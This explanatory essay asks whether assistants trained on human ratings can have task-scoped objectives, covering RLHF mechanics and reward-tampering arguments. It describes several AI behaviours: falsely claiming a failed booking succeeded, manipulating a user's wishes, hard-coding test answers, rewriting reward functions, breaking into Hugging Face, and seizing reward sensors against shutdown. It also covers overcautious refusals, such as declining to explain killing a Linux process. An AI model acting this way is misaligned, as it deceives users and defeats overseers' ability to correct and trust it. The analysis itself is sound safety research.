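# Human approval and satisfaction as training targets: whether AI assistants can have task-scoped objectives

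## Bounded AI services and training on human feedback

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. This skill alone does not make a helpful assistant, so developers train the model further, partly on people's opinions of its answers. Contractors compare two answers and pick the better one, and users press a thumbs-up button. Training then makes answers of the favoured kind more likely. Human approval, meaning a person's favourable judgement of an answer or action, therefore directly shapes what an assistant does. So does satisfaction, which means that a user is pleased with how an exchange went, whether or not they got what they wanted.

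An advanced AI system whose objective covers the whole world and the distant future may have reason to gather resources or to prevent people from switching it off, while a system that only has to finish its current task may not. A well-known proposal for safer AI relies on this difference. AI assistants seem at first to fit the proposal well, because their task ends once they have answered a request.

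### Services that do bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to be a large collection of AI services, each built for a given kind of task. He argued against the common picture of a single machine mind that plans ahead and picks whatever actions maximise some measure of value over future states of the world. Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes an AI service as delivering "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Some services would translate or design aircraft, and others would develop and test new services, so that the collection as a whole could come to do anything a general intelligence could.

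Translation is the report's recurring example. A good translator needs to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, and uses all of that knowledge to turn one text into another. Google's neural translation system, Drexler wrote, "has no goal beyond translating a given sentence", and greater intelligence would not change the scope of that goal.

The bounds matter because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues, agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful, among them staying in existence and acquiring resources. This argument is known as instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine with the sole goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve it by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, so a narrow subject does not make a goal safe. On Drexler's account,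 the protection comes from limiting how far the goal extends. Bostrom's argument covers goals of indefinite reach, and for tasks of "bounded scope and duration" the dangerous subgoals would only waste resources. A translation system with two seconds and a fixed computing budget gains nothing from a data centre it might acquire next year. Developers can reinforce the limit by training systems on objectives that penalise computing use and side effects. Heavy optimisation of that kind removes abilities the task does not need, much as the design of a racing car leaves no room for passengers.

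In an online discussion of these ideas, the blogger Peter McCluskey defined "bounded" more exactly, by which parts of space and time an objective is about rather than by a ceiling on how much value a system can assign to an outcome. A bounded system, in his words, "only cares about specific outputs of a specific process". For a deployed neural network that recognises patterns, that output is a description of its latest input. During training, each step concerns one small improvement to the algorithm that developers will later deploy. "Cares" is figurative, since the objective is normally implicit and an observer infers it from knowing how the system works. McCluskey was confident that general, superhuman AI could in principle consist of such parts, but unsure how practical that would be.

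Others were more skeptical. In *Comments on CAIS* (Drexler's "comprehensive AI services"), Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent. Shah objected that Drexler's reassurances apply better to a system that only executes what it has learned than to one that learns or plans while in use. In the comments under Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai reasonably warned that a bounded objective does not guarantee bounded effects. If someone asked a planning service for a way to cure cancer, the service could stay within its time and budget and still return a plan that would cause human extinction. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than the service, which seemed easier to deal with, though Shah could not fully say why.

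Drexler also wanted services to be informed by "strong models of human (dis)approval", which would learn from news, law, fiction and advice columns how people react to what others do, and then predict their reaction to a new plan. A self-driving car could choose its steering partly by the model's prediction of whether people would approve of the expected results. In this design the approval model is a separate, fixed component that only makes predictions. Drexler also mentions a less comfortable case, the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included keeping conversations going as long as possible. Present-day assistants are closer to XiaoIce in that people's reactions shape the system that talks to them.

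### Objectives that training produces

Whether a trained system has a bounded objective depends on what it has come to pursue, which its developers do not write into it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Training a neural network is also a search, for parameter settings that score well. The resulting network may be a bundle of rules of thumb, in which case it resembles the bottle cap. It may instead search through possible plans for those that rank high by some internal standard. There are then two objectives to consider, the one used to score the network during training and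 the one the network uses to rank plans.

Hubinger and colleagues call a model's internal objective a mesa-objective, but only if the model runs an explicit search. The broader term "learned objective" covers whatever a trained model pursues, whether or not it uses search, and what the model pursues is its target. Their toy example shows how the target can differ from what training rewarded. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical rewards in every training maze, so the rewards cannot favour either target. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects.

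Drexler makes a compatible point about reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards. The rewards adjust a model during training, and the finished model runs without them. Rewarding a model for gaining approval therefore does not show that it pursues approval, nor does rewarding it for doing a task show that it pursues only that task.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider when training is likely to produce a model with an objective of its own. Suppose training can spend a total effort P, that the model will face N kinds of situation, each needing its own solution, and that x is the amount of search the model does for itself when it meets one. Building a model able to do that much search costs f(x) of the training effort, and the remainder goes into rules of thumb, spread over all N kinds. The effort that reaches each situation is

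(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training that favours good performance everywhere will settle on the x that makes this largest. One more unit of search pays for itself as long as it costs less than N units of training effort. With few kinds of situation, rules of thumb win; with very many, search does. The paper cites Drexler's services as a way of keeping tasks restricted and such models unlikely. It also suggests that tasks involving predictions about people push the other way, because people pursue goals and a system able to reason about that can reuse the same machinery. A general assistant takes requests on any subject and deals with people all day, so both considerations count against it. They are theoretical considerations, however, and the authors call their formula a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

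Two definitions clarify the contrast with Drexler's services. A task-scoped objective gives a system no reason to affect anything beyond its assigned task. A world-directed objective can be met only if the world outside the system is in a certain state. An objective can be both. A self-driving car's objective of bringing its passenger to the station is world-directed because success depends on where the car ends up, and task-scoped because nothing after arrival counts. Drexler describes a far worse case, a program with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. That objective is world-directed but has no natural limit, so the program could bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid to profit.

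### How training on human feedback works

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can specify. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of three kinds of training that a language model now goes through after it has learned from raw text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to requests in the right format. RLHF and related methods fit the model to human preferences. The newest kind uses a program to check answers that are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics. Training uses preferences where no such check exists. Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish in *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course.

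The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The later stages of training started from the resulting model.

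Next came the ratings. A rating is the recorded sign of approval or satisfaction, and in this case it was a ranking: for each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers put between four and nine answers in order of preference. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a new answer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. The formula that ties the number to the comparisons dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

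P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large gap in favour of A gives close to 100%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is an early paper in which people compared short video clips of a system's behaviour. It likens the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win, and treats reward as a hidden factor that explains the person's choices.

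Suppose a user asks why bread dough has to rest, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. From the gap of 1.0, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability σ(1.0), or 73%. The labeller picks B. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is −ln(0.27) = 1.31. It would have been 0.31 if the labeller had picked A. To reduce the penalty, training pushes B's score up and A's score down, each in proportion to the 73% probability the model gave A. If training adjusted the scores directly with a step size of 0.5, A would fall to 0.83, B would rise to 0.57, and the predicted probability of choosing A would fall to 57%. Training actually changes the network's parameters, so the scores of similar answers to other prompts move as well. If a hundred labellers compared the same two answers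 and 73 chose A, the upward and downward pushes would balance at a gap of almost exactly 1.

The scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift them to make the labellers' own example answers average 0. A score of 1.2 therefore shows how an answer compares with other answers, not an absolute amount of approval. The underlying data are also noisy. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and when they were split into groups, reward models predicted the choices of a group they had not learned from with about 70% accuracy.

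The last step trains the assistant itself. Engineers call the model in training the policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves older skills, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and an answer y is on average

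r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model trained only to imitate the labellers. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from that model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. The term is included because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labellers, and without the penalty the policy will find answers that the reward model scores highly but the labellers would not.

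The size of β has a large effect. If training reached the exact maximum, it would multiply the odds of A over B by e raised to the power of the score gap divided by β. If the policy was at first equally likely to give either bread answer, the original gap of 1.0 would make the odds about 7 to 1 in favour of A with β at 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 with β at 0.1. At the lower value the policy would almost always give A, although 27 labellers in 100 did not prefer it.

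In InstructGPT's training, each episode had one prompt and one answer and ended when the reward model scored the answer, which made it as short and self-contained as translating a sentence. No labeller took part while the policy was learning. The reward came from a fixed model of judgements that people had already made, although the researchers could collect new comparisons and repeat the cycle. The labellers were also mostly judging on behalf of the customers who had written the prompts, and had to guess what those customers intended. Ouyang and colleagues therefore described their model as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly the labellers and the researchers.

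Users are a second source of ratings. Lambert shows ChatGPT asking users to choose between two answers side by side, and other products offering a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, which provide a single bit of information. A thumbs-up doesn't compare two answers, so the reward model estimates the chance that an answer will receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used this approach at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning. A ten-percentage-point increase in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

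Because only about one message in a thousand receives a heart reaction, Han and colleagues assembled a million examples in which one in ten had a heart, and trained a reward model to distinguish those with hearts from those without. They combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), giving the heart score a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In a live test, the second version drew 28% more hearts than a model trained without the heart score. The researchers call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. Their reward model learned from past reactions, but a company can also keep retraining an assistant on reactions from its current users.

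Approval and satisfaction are states of a person's mind, so they are facts about the world outside the assistant. Can an assistant trained to earn them have an objective limited to its assigned task, or is that objective already about the world?

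## Approval, satisfaction, ratings and scores

The argument that such an assistant cannot have a task-scoped objective has four premises:

1. The training signal reports a person's state of mind.
2. A person's state of mind is a fact about the world outside the system.
3. Training produces an objective about whatever the signal reports.
4. An objective about an outside fact gives a system reason to act beyond its assigned task.

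If the signal measures someone's state of mind, and training produces an objective about whatever the signal measures, then the assistant's objective is about that person's state of mind. A person's state of mind is a fact about the outside world, so the objective is world-directed, and by the last premise it gives the assistant reason to act beyond its task. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument applies to more than chatbots, since a translation system trained on readers' ratings would have the objective of pleasing its readers, and translating well would be only one way to do that.

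A participant in the online discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gave an extreme version of the worry behind premise 4. If a very capable system cares how its outputs look to an observer with incomplete knowledge, its obvious strategy is to "seize the sensors and optimize what they see really hard". The participant doubted that human feedback would lead to this, because it rewards a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good, so the system should end up pursuing some of what is good. This is a doubt about premise 3, and it assumes that a system can learn more than one thing from a rating.

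### What "human approval" can refer to

The phrase can refer to at least seven things, and a trained model could in principle pursue any of them. In the earlier example of the user who asks why bread dough has to rest, the things closest to the assistant are features of the text, such as its length or confident tone. The reward model's score and the recorded rating come next, then the rater's approval, which the rating normally reflects. The user, who may not be the rater, is satisfied to some degree on reading the answer and perhaps to a different degree the next day. The last is the outcome the user wanted, which is probably a better loaf.

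The forum post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between the states an agent tries to bring about, such as a better loaf of bread, and the measure it uses to judge a state's value. A reward score is naturally a measure, but a model could also treat a high score as a state to bring about. It might then pursue the score regardless of what the score was supposed to measure.

In practice, a response can score well without being useful. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes reward models that overvalue phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, so that training leads the assistant to overuse them. The paper's example is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program. Lambert also points out that a single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects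 of the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

Approval differs from satisfaction because it is a judgement about something and can be mistaken. A rater who approves of an answer for its accuracy is wrong if the answer is inaccurate, while a user who feels pleased is pleased whatever the facts. In one early experiment, people who judged videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Raters of text can make the same mistake, especially in a hurry. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, guidelines for rating Google's earlier chatbot Bard told workers in some cases to rely on their current knowledge or a quick web search, adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned doses of a blood pressure drug.

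### Feeling satisfied and having a desire fulfilled

Philosophers who study well-being distinguish between fulfilling a desire and feeling satisfied. The desire-fulfilment theory holds that what is good for people is getting what they want. In its standard forms, as Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is fulfilled if the wanted state of affairs occurs, even if the person never hears of it and feels nothing. In Derek Parfit's example, he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit finding out. Parfit's desire is fulfilled, but he gets no feeling of satisfaction from it. If the stranger had not recovered but someone told Parfit otherwise, he could feel satisfied even though his desire was unfulfilled.

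Parfit found it implausible that a recovery he never learns of makes his own life go better. One reply, which Heathwood has defended, is that a fulfilled desire benefits people only if they are aware that it is fulfilled. This implies that a spouse's affair does no harm if it stays secret and has no other effects. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester (2023) considers whether people must know, or at least believe, that a desire is satisfied in order to benefit to be one of the most important choices within desire satisfaction theory. On the separate question of happiness, Heathwood defends a theory of subjective desire satisfaction, in which happiness depends on how far people believe their desires are met.

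These debates are about what is good for people, but the competing answers also describe different targets for an assistant. To produce felt satisfaction, the assistant has to make the person believe they got what they wanted, whether or not they did. To fulfil a desire, it has to bring about what the person wants, but it doesn't have to tell anyone. If the person must also be aware that the desire is fulfilled, neither a false report nor an unreported success is enough.

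Many desire theorists, following Henry Sidgwick, count only what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. This excludes, for example, a longing for cherry pie that someone has only because they do not know they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Developers could handle mistaken approval the same way, by training an assistant on the approval a rater would give if fully informed. That target is more attractive than actual approval, but developers cannot record it directly and would have to estimate it from the judgements of people who know less.

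Fulfilment has its own weakness, because other people can change what someone wants. Parfit imagines injecting a person with an addictive drug and then supplying free doses for life. The person would wake each morning with a very strong desire for the drug and could fulfil it immediately, yet Parfit believes few people would accept the offer. An assistant that aimed to fulfil users' desires in general could similarly give them wants that are easy to meet. A safer target would have to specify which desires count, such as those the user had when making the request.

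### A failed booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to a friend's wedding. The airline's website returns an error after the payment page, but the user sees only the chat. The assistant could admit that the booking failed and suggest alternatives. It could claim that it has booked the flight. It could persuade the user that the trip is not worth the money. Or it could keep trying for 25 minutes, get the seat and confirm it. Marcus Williams and colleagues used failed bookings in a training experiment, but the 0-to-10 scores below are invented.

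This example rests on a few assumptions. A paid rater reads the conversation afterwards and can see the time of each message, but not the airline's records. The rater's guidelines allow at most 2 points if the user had to wait more than ten minutes. The reward model receives the text without the times, but it has learned that replies apologising for a delay tend to get low marks. A user who learns of the failure still has a fair chance of finding another flight. If the assistant talks a user out of the trip, the user stays at home and doesn't regret it.

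| Target | Admit the failure | Claim success | Talk the user out of it | Retry slowly and succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features (brief, confident confirmation) | 2 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Reward model's score | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Recorded rating | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater's approval | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| User's satisfaction when the chat ends | 3 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| User's satisfaction on the wedding day | 6 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
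| Outcome the user wanted | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The order of the four replies differs in every row. The reply that falsely claims success ranks first in five rows, because someone who sees only the conversation can't tell a false confirmation from a true one. It ranks last on the wedding day, when the airline turns the user away at the airport. If the rater could see the airline's records, approval of the false claim would fall sharply, but its score for text features would stay at 9 because the words would be the same.

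The rater's approval of the slow but successful reply is 8, but the rater follows the rule and records a 2. A model trained on the recorded rating would learn to give up early, which neither the rater nor the user wants.

If the assistant talks the user out of the trip, satisfaction and fulfilment differ, because on the wedding day the user is fairly content but has not got what they asked for. The 0 in the last row depends on counting the desire the user had at the start. The philosopher R. M. Hare counted only desires about what happens at the time one has them. By that standard the user's desire is fulfilled, because they now want to stay at home and are doing so. An example from Heathwood makes Hare's view attractive. Someone looks forward for years to skydiving on their 40th birthday but dreads it when the day comes, and it would be odd to insist that they jump. But that person changed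 their mind unprompted, whereas in the booking case the assistant changed the user's mind, and could raise its own score by doing so.

### Whether ratings report a state of mind

Premise 1 fits some kinds of rating much better than others. People still do a lot of the rating. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. It matters a lot for the argument how these people are supposed to judge what they read.

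The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian investigation based on interviews with ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. One described reading a prompt and two replies, choosing the reply that best matched the guidelines, and marking any violations. Another at first had 30 minutes for each task, and later only 15. A rater with no knowledge of astrophysics or mathematics had to check answers in both. When two raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference, and one worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. A rating settled this way may not reflect what both raters think. Google told the Guardian that these ratings help to measure its systems but do not directly affect its models, so the interviews are better evidence of how raters work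 than of what Gemini, Google's chatbot, has learned.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and should then answer as the designers would. They may provide evidence about a fact ("is this true?") or about a community ("would most people find this offensive?"). Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose choices settle how the system should behave. Asking raters simply which answer they prefer suits this last role, and it is also the most direct way to learn what they themselves approve of.

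InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cutoff when choosing labellers, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. To that extent, a labeller's ranking was a prediction of what the researchers would say. In work published the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Instructions often leave it unclear whose standards raters should apply. InstructGPT's labellers had to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne argues that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

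A defender of premise 1 can reply that applying a rule also involves a state of mind, since the rater has to believe that the rule applies. The rater does need that belief, but it is about the text. When a doctor writes "broken leg" in a patient's file, the note records the doctor's opinion, but it describes the patient's leg. Similarly, a rater who marks a reply for breaking the rule "Do not offer financial advice" is describing the reply. If training produced an objective about what the rating describes, the objective would concern the wording of replies, and the assistant could meet it without affecting anything else. The argument therefore fails at its first step for ratings of this kind. It is stronger for the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot attach to messages, since those users apply no guidelines and are mostly just reacting.

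Some ratings seem not to reflect any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, for cases where someone had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 136 (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 inconsistent cases in which prompt and reply were identical, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers by people who have no opinion, and 14 as preferences that people had formed on the spot. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

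These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other. They expect problems mainly with questions of value and with content too trivial to have a view about. The design of a rating scale can add to these problems. Lambert describes an eight-point scale, used for early Claude models, that had no middle option, so a rater who saw no difference between two answers still had to choose one.

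If such ratings were purely random, they would do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that 90% of people with a real preference choose answer A over answer B, but that 30% of all ratings are coin tosses. Answer A then wins

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

of the comparisons. The gap between the two reward scores settles at ln(0.78/0.22), about 1.27, where without the coin tosses it would have been ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. The signal is weaker, but A still wins and training still pushes towards what people prefer.

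The noise that Ghafouri and colleagues found was not harmless. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Wording also affected the scores. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. A reward model trained on such data would partly learn how raters react to phrasing. Inattention may explain some of this, but the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

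A rating may occasionally have no human judgement behind it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI contractors were reportedly fired for using AI to train ChatGPT* concerns workers who used AI to do part of their job, and developers also use automated graders on purpose. Noise and cheating only limit premise 1, because many ratings do report what someone thought of an answer, and training averages over many ratings. The distinction between a judgement and what it is about is a more serious problem for the premise, because it applies even to careful and honest raters.

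### Whether a state of mind is an outside fact

Premise 2 is much harder to deny. A person's approval or satisfaction exists in that person, not in the model, and the assistant can affect it only by doing something. Of the other candidate targets, features of the text are part of the assistant's own output. A fixed reward model's score lies outside the policy but depends only on the prompt and the answer. The recorded rating is also external, but it isn't a mental state, and someone with database access could change it without changing anyone's mind.

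Even for approval, premise 2 establishes less than it may seem to. What InstructGPT's policy wrote in training could not change the judgements that labellers had already made. When people do judge new answers, each answer helps to create the state of mind it is judged by. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then build one from whatever the question brings to mind. People make different choices about the same treatment depending on whether its description mentions a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, so even a truthful assistant has to choose between descriptions that will leave the user with different preferences. Some influence on the user's mind is therefore part of the task. An explanation of why dough has to rest is supposed to change what the user thinks about dough, and if it is good, the user will probably approve.

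## What decides which target a trained model pursues

A clear explanation of why bread dough has to rest will probably win the user's approval, and training then makes similar explanations more likely. Premise 3 is the further claim that the model comes to pursue the approval itself. But the model could also come to pursue clear writing or a high score, or it could pick up good habits without pursuing anything. All of these lead to much the same explanations during training, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which the model has learned.

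### The message and what it stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would end up pursuing the reward signal itself. They analysed an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Such an agent can never separate "the message from the referent", meaning the reward from what people meant by it. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

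Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to work out how its actions lead to reward, and two hypotheses fit its experience: a "distal" model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, and a "proximal" model, in which it equals the number the camera sees.

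In ordinary operation the two numbers are always the same, so more experience does not help. By Bayes' rule,

P(distal | data) / P(proximal | data) = [P(distal) / P(proximal)] × [P(data | distal) / P(data | proximal)]

and the last factor is 1 whenever both models predict the data equally well. The agent can settle the matter only by making the numbers differ, for example by holding a sheet of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. The reward then follows the paper, which refutes the distal model. Hypotheses about the signal itself survive tests of this kind, because the signal is what the agent receives.

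From then on, the agent does best by ensuring that the camera always sees a 1. Cohen thinks this would require taking over the world, since people would switch off an agent they caught doing anything less. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that it would be easier for the agent to alter its own code. Cohen replied that a memory cell set to the maximum is worth little if someone shuts the computer down the next day. For an agent with a long future, even raising the chance of uninterrupted reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% would justify a lot of effort, including defending against comets.

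Cohen also considers a person who reports their satisfaction by entering a number into a computer. On the distal model, the reward comes from the person's satisfaction, and Cohen points out that the person might not be satisfied if an AI took over the world to keep them that way. On the proximal model, the reward comes from whatever number reaches the computer. So if Cohen is right, an advanced agent that learns from reports of satisfaction will not have satisfaction as its objective. That would make premise 3 false, but it would not help the case for task-scoped objectives, because the agent would have even more reason to act beyond its task.

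### Assumptions behind the argument

The argument needs six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for useful information.
- It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
- Experiments cost it little.
- Its possible actions are rich enough that some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
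- It can beat less capable opponents, including the people who would try to stop it.

To support the assumption about hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must guess early on what earns points in a new game, test its guesses, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. Cohen argues that some valuable real-world work also requires a system to find out on the job what it should achieve. AI assistants fit this description only in part. InstructGPT's training used the reward model's score to adjust the policy's parameters, but the policy never received the score as input. An assistant does receive requests, corrections and thanks as input, and could treat those as evidence about its goal. The user's words would then be the "message", and they are harder to confuse with what they refer to than a bare number is.

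Rational planning is also avoidable. Cohen has designed an agent without it for safety reasons, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce rational planners unless developers deliberately prevent this.

A rough calculation shows when an experiment is worth its cost. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of p, a test costs c units of reward, and control of the signal would add g to each of the T rewards still to come. Testing pays if

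p · g · T > c

With p at 0.01, g at 0.2 and 10,000 rewards to come, the left side is 20, so a test that loses 1 unit of reward is well worth running. With only five rewards to come, the left side is 0.01 and the test is not worth running. Cohen accepts that the argument fails for "myopic" agents, which consider only their next few rewards. By this reasoning, a test would have gained nothing in InstructGPT's training, where each episode ended after one answer.

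The probability p can also be tiny. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than "there is a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess and sends reward when it registers a win". It would also be hard for the program to test the second idea by moving pieces. This protects general assistants less, because an assistant that needs to understand computers and companies for its work can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

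A host asked whether developers could hold up the sheet of paper themselves a few times during training. Cohen answered that they would also have to tell the agent that the resulting rewards did not count, for example by pressing a button. The proximal model would then still fit the training data with a small addition, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such additions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to test whether this works.

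The assumptions about taking control drew more objections. The hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that several AI systems of similar ability might restrain one another. Cohen expected such systems to cooperate in securing all their rewards and leave people out. However, these assumptions are about what an agent could achieve, not what it pursues, which is the subject of premise 3. An assistant that can't seize anything could still have its score as its target.

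### Reward as a shaper of habits

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations inside the model led to it, and doesn't naturally become what the trained system wants. If a robot earns reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the circuits that make it reach for rubbish, and reward itself may play no part in how the robot chooses its actions. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea compared this to dog breeding. Always breeding from the dog that is best at a trick produces dogs that are good at the trick, although no dog learns that it is being selected.

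Cohen replied that for narrow systems the two sides differ only in wording. One person says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, and another says that it just wants to win. But Cohen asked of systems that are much better than people at obtaining reward, "is that really going to happen without trying?" In an unfamiliar video game, the system has to learn what counts as success from something it observes, and it may be able to interfere with whatever it observes.

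The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a system has to discover its goal while running. Assistants often do, since users want different things, but they can usually discover it by reading the request, without thinking about scores.

Language models later became known for cheating on tests, for instance by writing the expected answers straight into a program instead of making it work. Turner returned to the subject and argued that people use the term "reward hacking" for two different things. One is scoring well in an unintended way, such as hard-coding answers, which training may simply have reinforced. The other is wanting reward for its own sake, which would lead a system to choose a higher score over a completed task whenever it could not have both. Turner saw a great deal of cheating but hardly any sign of that preference. In an Anthropic experiment, a Claude model that could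 rewrite its own reward function did so in well under 1% of trials. Turner also cautioned that a model that mentions "getting reward" in its written reasoning may only mean doing well, or may be imitating what people have written about AI.

Turner has given up one of the original arguments from 2022, that a system was very unlikely to start out seeking reward because it would not know what reward was early in training. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before anyone rates its answers. Training on those ratings could therefore strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

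Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes current models as already widely reward-seeking, meaning they reason about what their grader would reward and act accordingly. The grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, whether a person, a reward model or a program. A reward-seeking model may still behave as intended. For example, it may notice that it could hard-code the test answers but decide against it because the grader would probably catch it. Meinke expects such a model to behave badly once it believes that graders are absent or easy to fool.

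Meinke's main example is an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of high reward. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so a trick reinforced in training is a poor explanation. The incident is stronger evidence against Turner's prediction than hard-coded tests are, though it still depends on an inference about why the models did it. Meinke and Turner also define reward-seeking differently. Meinke counts a model that tries to please any kind of overseer it imagines, whereas Turner's test requires a model to prefer reward to a completed task and to try to influence the reward signal. Direct measurements are mixed so far. Researchers found growing reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

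Even if Turner is right, a trained system may have an objective that reaches beyond its task. A commenter on the forum post *Physics of RL* imagined a powerful health assistant whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might suggest good exercise routines, as its developers intended. It might, without considering reward, force the user into endless cardio and prevent anyone from switching it off. Or it might seize control of its own reward signal, which is the only one of the three outcomes that Turner's view counts against.

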